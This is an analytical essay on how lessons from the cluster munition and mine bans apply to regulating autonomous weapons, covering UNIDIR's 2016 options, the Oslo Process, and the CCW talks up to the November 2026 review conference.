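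The exception is a further problem for the analogy because states accepted automated target detection as a safeguard. A SMArt shell arguably fits the common definition of an autonomous weapon, because once the gun crew fires it, they cannot choose which vehicle it hits. Opponents of new rules can fairly point out that states in a negotiation driven by humanitarian concerns preferred a weapon that finds its own target to one that scatters bomblets blindly.

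But negotiators were trying to prevent area effects and duds. They required a submunition to find one object but didn't require that object to be the right one. The shell's other limits do much to protect civilians. It searches for seconds, over a patch of ground that someone has just chosen, whereas the accident with the bus on the road took an hour to develop. A drone that circles for hours could carry the same sensor without either limit. The exception is a reasonable argument for allowing autonomous weapons that attack military vehicles within a small area and a short time, which is close to what the ICRC proposes, but it has little bearing on other autonomous weapons.

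### Three options from 2016

In its 2016 paper on accidents, UNIDIR gave governments three options for dealing with autonomous weapons. The most ambitious was to prohibit them under the precautionary principle, either by treaty or through a moratorium lasting until states agreed on how to prevent accidents and how to verify that the standards were being met. UNIDIR added that, to be effective, such a system would have to require those who want the weapons to show that they are safe. Borrie had described the same reversal in 2009, but the UNIDIR paper does not mention cluster munitions, so the connection is an inference.

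UNIDIR's own models were the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The chemical treaty covers any toxic chemical unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, and states can update its lists of substances. UNIDIR thought a general rule like this might help a ban keep up with technology, although it called the prospects for a prohibition "dim". The model does not fit very well, because purpose does not separate acceptable armed drones from the others. A waterworks can show that it keeps chlorine to treat water, but every army that buys an armed drone intends to use it as a weapon. The cluster treaty's list of physical conditions looks easier to adapt.

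It is also unclear what would count as proof of safety. If a weapon has a failure probability of *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A tester therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to say that it is below one in 10,000. The result holds only for conditions like those of the trials, which was the problem with the M-85. UNIDIR noted that Google had driven its autonomous cars more than two million kilometres by 2016 and still wanted considerably more testing. UNIDIR found it hard to picture equivalent testing for a weapon.

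Governments could fairly object that a standard nobody can meet is effectively a ban. But a reversed burden of proof need not mean proving a failure rate, as the exception for sensor-fuzed shells shows. The owners had to show that the weapon had certain features, and an inspector could easily check two of them, the number and weight of the submunitions. The equivalent for an autonomous weapon might be limits on how long it searches, over what area and for which objects. These limits would be harder to inspect because an army can change a software setting overnight.

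The second option was a common framework of technical standards, with procedures for verification and risk assessment, training for users, and fail-safes. UNIDIR took it from two legal scholars and liked their insistence on generating information about risk. But it thought that the chances of such a framework developing from existing weapons reviews were "unclear, at best", and that fail-safes might turn out to be "a pipe dream".

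The least ambitious option was for diplomats to include accidents in the talks they were already holding. UNIDIR conceded that this "might not solve anything", though it would make officials aware of the problem. Governments have come closest to taking up this option. The testing and reliability requirements in the CCW group's July 2026 draft also partly cover the second option.

UNIDIR was firmest about the danger of doing nothing. Some governments wanted to "wait and see", while others thought an arms race was inevitable. UNIDIR replied that people shape technology as well as being shaped by it, and that hesitation could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". This answers fatalism well, but it is a weaker answer to a government that honestly expects to learn something by waiting. A better answer is Borrie's observation in *Unacceptable Harm* that defence ministries can be expected to fight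 for whatever is already in their arsenals, with whatever argument is expedient. Waiting may produce better information, but it also gives more states time to acquire the weapons, which their ministries would then defend.

### Acting before there are casualties

Campaigners against cluster munitions could cite casualty figures. By May 2007 the aid organisation Handicap International had confirmed at least 13,306 casualties, almost 98% of them civilians, and estimated the true total at between 55,000 and 100,000. No comparable count exists for autonomous weapons, and there may never be one. Deminers can find a failed bomblet years after a war and identify its type, but a drone that picked its own target leaves the same crater as one steered by an operator, and usually only the army that launched it has the records. This is perhaps the best argument for reversing the burden of proof, since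 critics cannot reasonably be asked for evidence that only the users hold.

The cluster ban was partly preventive, because most of the bomblets in the world's stockpiles had never hurt anyone. At the Oslo conference, UNIDIR's director, Patricia Lewis, compared the evidence to that on avian flu and climate change, where much remained unknown but governments knew enough to act. A year later New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, likened a treaty to a fence at the top of a cliff rather than an ambulance at the bottom. Borrie quotes Goff's remark in his book, and he used the ambulance image again in his 2023 speech on autonomous weapons. The saying is common, so its reuse is only a weak link between cluster munitions and autonomous weapons.

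Lewis and Goff were still reasoning from harm that a known weapon had already done. Campaigners usually cite blinding lasers as an example of a ban that came before the harm. In October 1995 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The ICRC had earlier held meetings of experts, which Borrie credits with helping to start the negotiations.

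The precedent shows that a lack of casualties does not rule out a ban, even under the CCW's consensus rule, but it is a weaker guide in other respects. Eye doctors could predict what a strong laser would do to a retina regardless of who fired it or where, while the harm from an autonomous weapon depends on where an army uses it, for how long and against what. The laser ban also required armies to give up little. They could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and few had planned around the weapon they lost. Autonomy is a feature that armies can add to almost any weapon, and some of them expect a great deal from it. A ban on a narrow class, such as autonomous weapons that target people, would be much closer to the 1995 protocol than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

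### The case for more precise weapons

Precaution does harm if it keeps a better weapon from replacing an old one. The United States argued in a 2018 working paper for the CCW group that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties, for example by making munitions more accurate or by making them self-destruct or deactivate. The cluster treaty requires something very similar to the second example in sensor-fuzed shells. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has also argued that a robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, as a frightened soldier might.

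Borrie had heard an earlier version of this argument in the CCW, where military experts warned that without cluster munitions they would have to use something worse. In one of their scenarios, an anti-aircraft gun stands on a dam above a village. A large bomb might break the dam and drown everyone below, so they presented bomblets as the humane choice. He replied that one can also imagine a scenario in which nerve gas is useful, and that humanitarian law also applies to any weapon used instead.

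This deals with the case of the dam, but not with a claim about averages. If, over hundreds of attacks, an autonomous munition killed half as many civilians as weapons that people control, keeping it out of service would lead to more civilian deaths. The precautionary principle does not settle whether that mistake is worse than allowing a harmful weapon. A reversed burden of proof obliges the army making the claim to support it with records of attacks and a fair comparison with human-controlled weapons, and a promise that future weapons could harm fewer civilians would not be enough.

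Some states answer that they already check whether new weapons are lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the protocol's members to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The campaign group Article 36 takes its name from this provision. UNIDIR notes that some governments would rather handle autonomous weapons through national reviews of this kind than through new rules. They have a point, because a review happens before an army fields the weapon, and reviewers can examine secret test data that diplomats won't see.

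However, each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Norway and Switzerland were both bound by Article 36 while they held M-85s, but this obligation did not lead them to discover the failure rate that the study in Lebanon found. Minds changed because governments had to defend their figures in front of deminers, campaigners and other states. Moreover, states review whether a weapon is lawful, and a lawful weapon can still be prone to accidents.

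Riordan records that defenders of cluster munitions likewise said existing law was sufficient because it already prohibited indiscriminate attacks. Their critics pointed to the hundreds of civilians whom that law had failed to protect in recent wars. Docherty (2007), in *A Historical Argument for a Cluster Munitions Convention*, argued that a treaty on the specific weapon would clarify the general law and make it easier to follow and enforce. This argument does not depend on a casualty count, so it applies to autonomous weapons more easily than the critics' reply does.

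### What is already in use

In 2016 UNIDIR wrote that armies had deployed few, if any, weapons that were autonomous in a general way. Weapons with narrower autonomy already existed. Air defence systems such as the Patriot had automatic modes, and since the 1990s Israel had sold the Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it.

In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 and other drones against retreating fighters the year before. It described them as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone acting on its own had killed anyone, which illustrates how hard such evidence is to get. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones whose software takes over the final approach once an operator has picked a target, so jamming the radio link no longer stops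 the attack. Most definitions would not count these drones as fully autonomous, because a person still chooses what to hit. But they already carry a camera, a computer and an explosive charge, and letting them choose targets as well may take little more than a software update.

It is therefore too late to act before anyone has used a weapon that finds its own target. In 2023 Borrie aimed only to have limits in place before such weapons came into wide use. That is still possible for weapons that would seek out people or search large areas for hours. The ban on cluster munitions came some forty years after the bombing of Laos, but it still kept millions of bomblets from reaching a battlefield.

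## States and civil society in the treaty talks

The governments that banned cluster munitions had to negotiate outside the CCW. They broke away in November 2006 at the convention's third review conference, where members met, as they do about every five years, to decide what to work on next. Israel had fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon that summer. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) recounts that around 30 countries called for action, but the consensus rule gave them no way to start negotiations that other members did not want. On the closing day, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that his country would hold its own conference in Oslo three months later. The review conference agreed only that experts would meet the next year to discuss explosive remnants of war, with a focus on cluster munitions.

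### Mines and explosive remnants of war

Norway was following the example of the Ottawa Process. In May 1996 the members of the CCW had tightened their rules on mines but had not banned the weapons. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Austria wrote the first drafts. Governments that wanted a full say had to endorse the aim of a ban beforehand, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes in the final negotiation. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, among other changes. The other governments refused, and it stayed out of the treaty. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

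Rosy Cave's chapter in the 2006 UNIDIR volume compares these talks with the CCW's negotiations on explosive remnants of war, which produced a protocol in November 2003. The protocol makes whoever controls the land after a war responsible for clearing it. Armies must record what they fired, share that information with the people who clear it, and help with clearance on land they no longer control. Many of these duties apply only "where feasible", and the protocol does not prohibit any weapon. But China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States later joined it, and none of them has joined the mine ban.

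CCW members extended the convention to civil wars in 2001 and adopted a legally binding protocol in 2003, so some press coverage of the autonomous weapons talks is wrong to claim that the CCW has made no law in 30 years. Critics could fairly say that it has not produced a new protocol since 2003, or prohibited a type of weapon since it banned blinding lasers in 1995.

Borrie saw merit in the view that CCW members restrict a weapon mainly when they think it has little military value. The 2003 protocol fits this view, because it did not require any army to give up a weapon. But the view becomes circular if the only evidence that a state did not value a weapon is that it agreed to restrict it. Cluster munitions are a better test, because several governments made clear before the talks that they wanted to keep them, and the CCW did not restrict them.

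### Who did what in the Oslo Process

Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru ran the Oslo Process, hosting meetings and writing the drafts. CCW diplomats usually put square brackets around disputed words, so one government can keep its objection in the text until the end. In the Oslo Process, the organisers revised the draft according to how much support they judged each proposal had, so a government with few allies could not hold up the text.

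At the Wellington talks in February 2008, a group made up mostly of American allies, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, wanted exceptions for some of their own weapons and legal protection for soldiers who fight alongside a country that still uses cluster munitions. The organisers put such proposals in a separate compendium and kept the strong draft treaty as the starting point. Governments that wanted to negotiate in Dublin in May had to endorse a declaration first, as in the Ottawa Process.

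The ICRC contributed legal authority. In Vienna the previous December, Britain, France and others had cited its language about inaccurate and unreliable bomblets to argue that accurate and reliable ones should stay legal. According to Borrie, the ICRC replied sharply that it had been describing what made cluster munitions unacceptable, not offering criteria for exceptions. It added that the description covered virtually every cluster munition used until then, which made it hard for governments to keep citing the ICRC in support of exceptions.

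Campaigners in the Cluster Munition Coalition checked technical claims by states that owned cluster munitions, as they did with the M-85, and worked closely with the organising governments. Survivors also spoke to delegates. At a conference in Belgrade in October 2007, 22 of the 37 governments present were from affected countries. Borrie met the Serbian survivor Slađan Vučković there and later interviewed him and his father for his history of the ban. Survivors also attended the Dublin conference, where many delegates turned to applaud them after adopting the treaty.

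It is hard to say how many votes the survivors changed, but the affected countries measurably changed who was negotiating. By the Vienna conference, 138 countries had registered, while the CCW had 104 members. Many of the newcomers had never joined the CCW and cared more about what cluster munitions did to people than about their military use.

On 28 May 2008 the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions, and two days later 107 states adopted the treaty banning them. To win the support of US allies, they had included Article 21, which lets members take part in joint operations with states that have not joined. Campaigners sharply criticised the article.

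The Oslo Process also put pressure on the CCW. In June 2007, four months after the Oslo conference, the United States announced that it now supported CCW negotiations on cluster munitions, though not a ban. That November the members agreed to "negotiate a proposal". Borrie doubts that they would have agreed even to this without the rival talks.

These CCW talks failed in 2011. The United States backed a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. About 50 states, including Norway, Austria and Mexico, rejected it because it would have legitimized weapons that their own treaty prohibited. Norway had earlier left the CCW talks to avoid the consensus rule, but that rule now helped it block a weak draft.

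### Autonomous weapons reach the CCW

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began its public work in London in April 2013. Several of its leaders, including Jody Williams and Thomas Nash, had worked on the earlier bans. A year later CCW members held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons. In December 2016 a review conference set up the formal expert group, as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records.

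The group agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles in 2019, and the 2021 review conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let governments work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces how support for that text grew. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 had taken that position.

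By the autumn of 2026, seven governments in favour of a treaty (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending in a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Four of them had helped to run the Oslo Process. The chair of the committee that would handle the question came from Peru, another Oslo organiser. He proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

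### The review conference of November 2026

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda on the first day. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers, who attend without being members. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats had expected Russia to object to observer organisations, including the European Union, speaking. In November 2024, Russia had similarly refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, and members had to meet informally, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

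Such disputes use up time and threaten the participation of deminers, doctors, survivors and researchers, who can normally speak in the CCW only as observers or as guests of a government. Borrie's approach depends on these people taking part.

The United States proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Most of the other governments wanted more. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That was about twice as many as the 46 states that backed Norway's declaration at the start of the Oslo Process.

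In the last two days, its members gave up most of what they wanted. The fullest account is Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. By Thursday evening, the operative parts of the proposed mandate were all in square brackets. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to define, and after several more versions it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone, and members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

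Much of this happened in private, and Løvold's employer was not neutral. But the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed the central point. He said some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

The change of verb probably matters less than campaigners fear. In 2019, on a proposal led by Russia, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, whereas the mandate for autonomous weapons leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Deleting "prohibitions and restrictions" also removed the best indication of what the instrument should contain. The mandate resembles the CCW's 2007 mandate on cluster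 munitions; talks under that mandate failed.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Members agreed for the first time to produce an instrument of some kind. But if they must decide by consensus whether it will be binding, any of the 128 members could veto that too.

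### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The usual argument for staying in the CCW is that its members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, and any rules they accept would bind the armies most likely to use the weapons. The 2003 protocol shows that such states can agree to rules through the CCW when the obligations are light. Governments that stay can also block a text that would legitimise the weapons they want to prohibit, as in 2011. They lose little by attending, provided they do not wait for the CCW before taking other action.

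Campaigners have also pointed to a way within the convention to get around the veto. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 any member can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. A majority is 65 members, and the campaign counted 66 that had endorsed the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations. That is a narrow margin, and a government that supports negotiations by consensus may not want to force them on Russia and the United States. Under Article 8, such a conference also adopts protocols "in the same manner" as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents would surely argue that they could still veto the final protocol.

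Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They could copy Norway and invite whoever wants to come. A small group can start quickly and set conditions for taking part, but it needs a government willing to host and pay for the talks. Støre made his offer in 2006 before the review conference had closed, but none of the accounts of the last night in 2026 mentions a similar one.

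The other possibility is the General Assembly, which includes every UN member and decides by vote, so no single state can block a decision. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, and Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for another in October 2026. These votes overstate support for a treaty, since a government can vote for more discussion without wanting binding rules. The campaign's August paper counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, which is probably a better guide.

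Two earlier treaties show how differently the General Assembly route can turn out. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The United States voted in favour, and China, which had abstained, joined in 2020. In 2017, 122 states adopted a ban on nuclear weapons after the Assembly voted to start negotiations. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and none has joined since.

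An autonomous weapons treaty could resemble either of these, depending partly on its scope. China and other producers might eventually accept limits on where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. They are less likely to accept a ban on all weapons that choose their own targets. But a narrow treaty would also be easier to agree on in the CCW, so the case for moving the talks elsewhere is strongest for governments that want strict rules.

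States could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW and still take part in CCW talks. Most governments in the Oslo Process also took part in the CCW talks on cluster munitions, and the prospect of a treaty elsewhere shifted the United States' position more than years of argument in Geneva had. In 2026, Russia and the United States could refuse the majority's text without having to worry about what the majority would do next.

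### Bans without the main military powers

The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither the mine ban nor the cluster munition ban. But members of the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and members of the cluster munition ban have destroyed shells and bombs containing about 179 million bomblets. The bans also influenced some non-members. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and its last manufacturer of cluster munitions, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate.

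The influence weakened when a large war began. Russia has used cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine. The United States started sending Ukraine cluster munitions in July 2023 and anti-personnel mines in November 2024, although Ukraine is a party to the mine ban treaty. Stigma seems to have discouraged governments from using these weapons when they had little need of them, but much less once they thought the weapons could affect the outcome of a war.

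Members have also started to leave. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munition ban. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and they argued that the Russian threat had changed their defence needs. Under the mine ban, a country cannot complete its withdrawal while it is at war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for.

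The withdrawals support Borrie's objection to calling mines useless, since five governments that had given them up decided they were worth having after all. The withdrawals also extend his point about military value, because a state's estimate of a weapon can rise again after it has signed. But the great majority of members have stayed in both treaties, and the departures come from one region next to one war. They do not show that the bans have collapsed, or that the main military powers would have been more likely to stay if they had joined.

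A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to uphold. A stigma works only if people can tell who has broken the rule, and outsiders can seldom prove that a drone chose its own target. The weapons are also easy to obtain. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on risks from AI, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some of them.

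Such a treaty could still have practical effects. Members could refuse to export parts or software for prohibited weapons, to host the weapons, or to take part in operations that use them. A state outside the treaty might worry about losing its allies' help, as the United States said it did over cluster munitions. The pressure would be greatest if the treaty included NATO members and countries that make sensors and chips. But several of the NATO members closest to Russia have just left the mine ban and now see drones as a large part of their defence.
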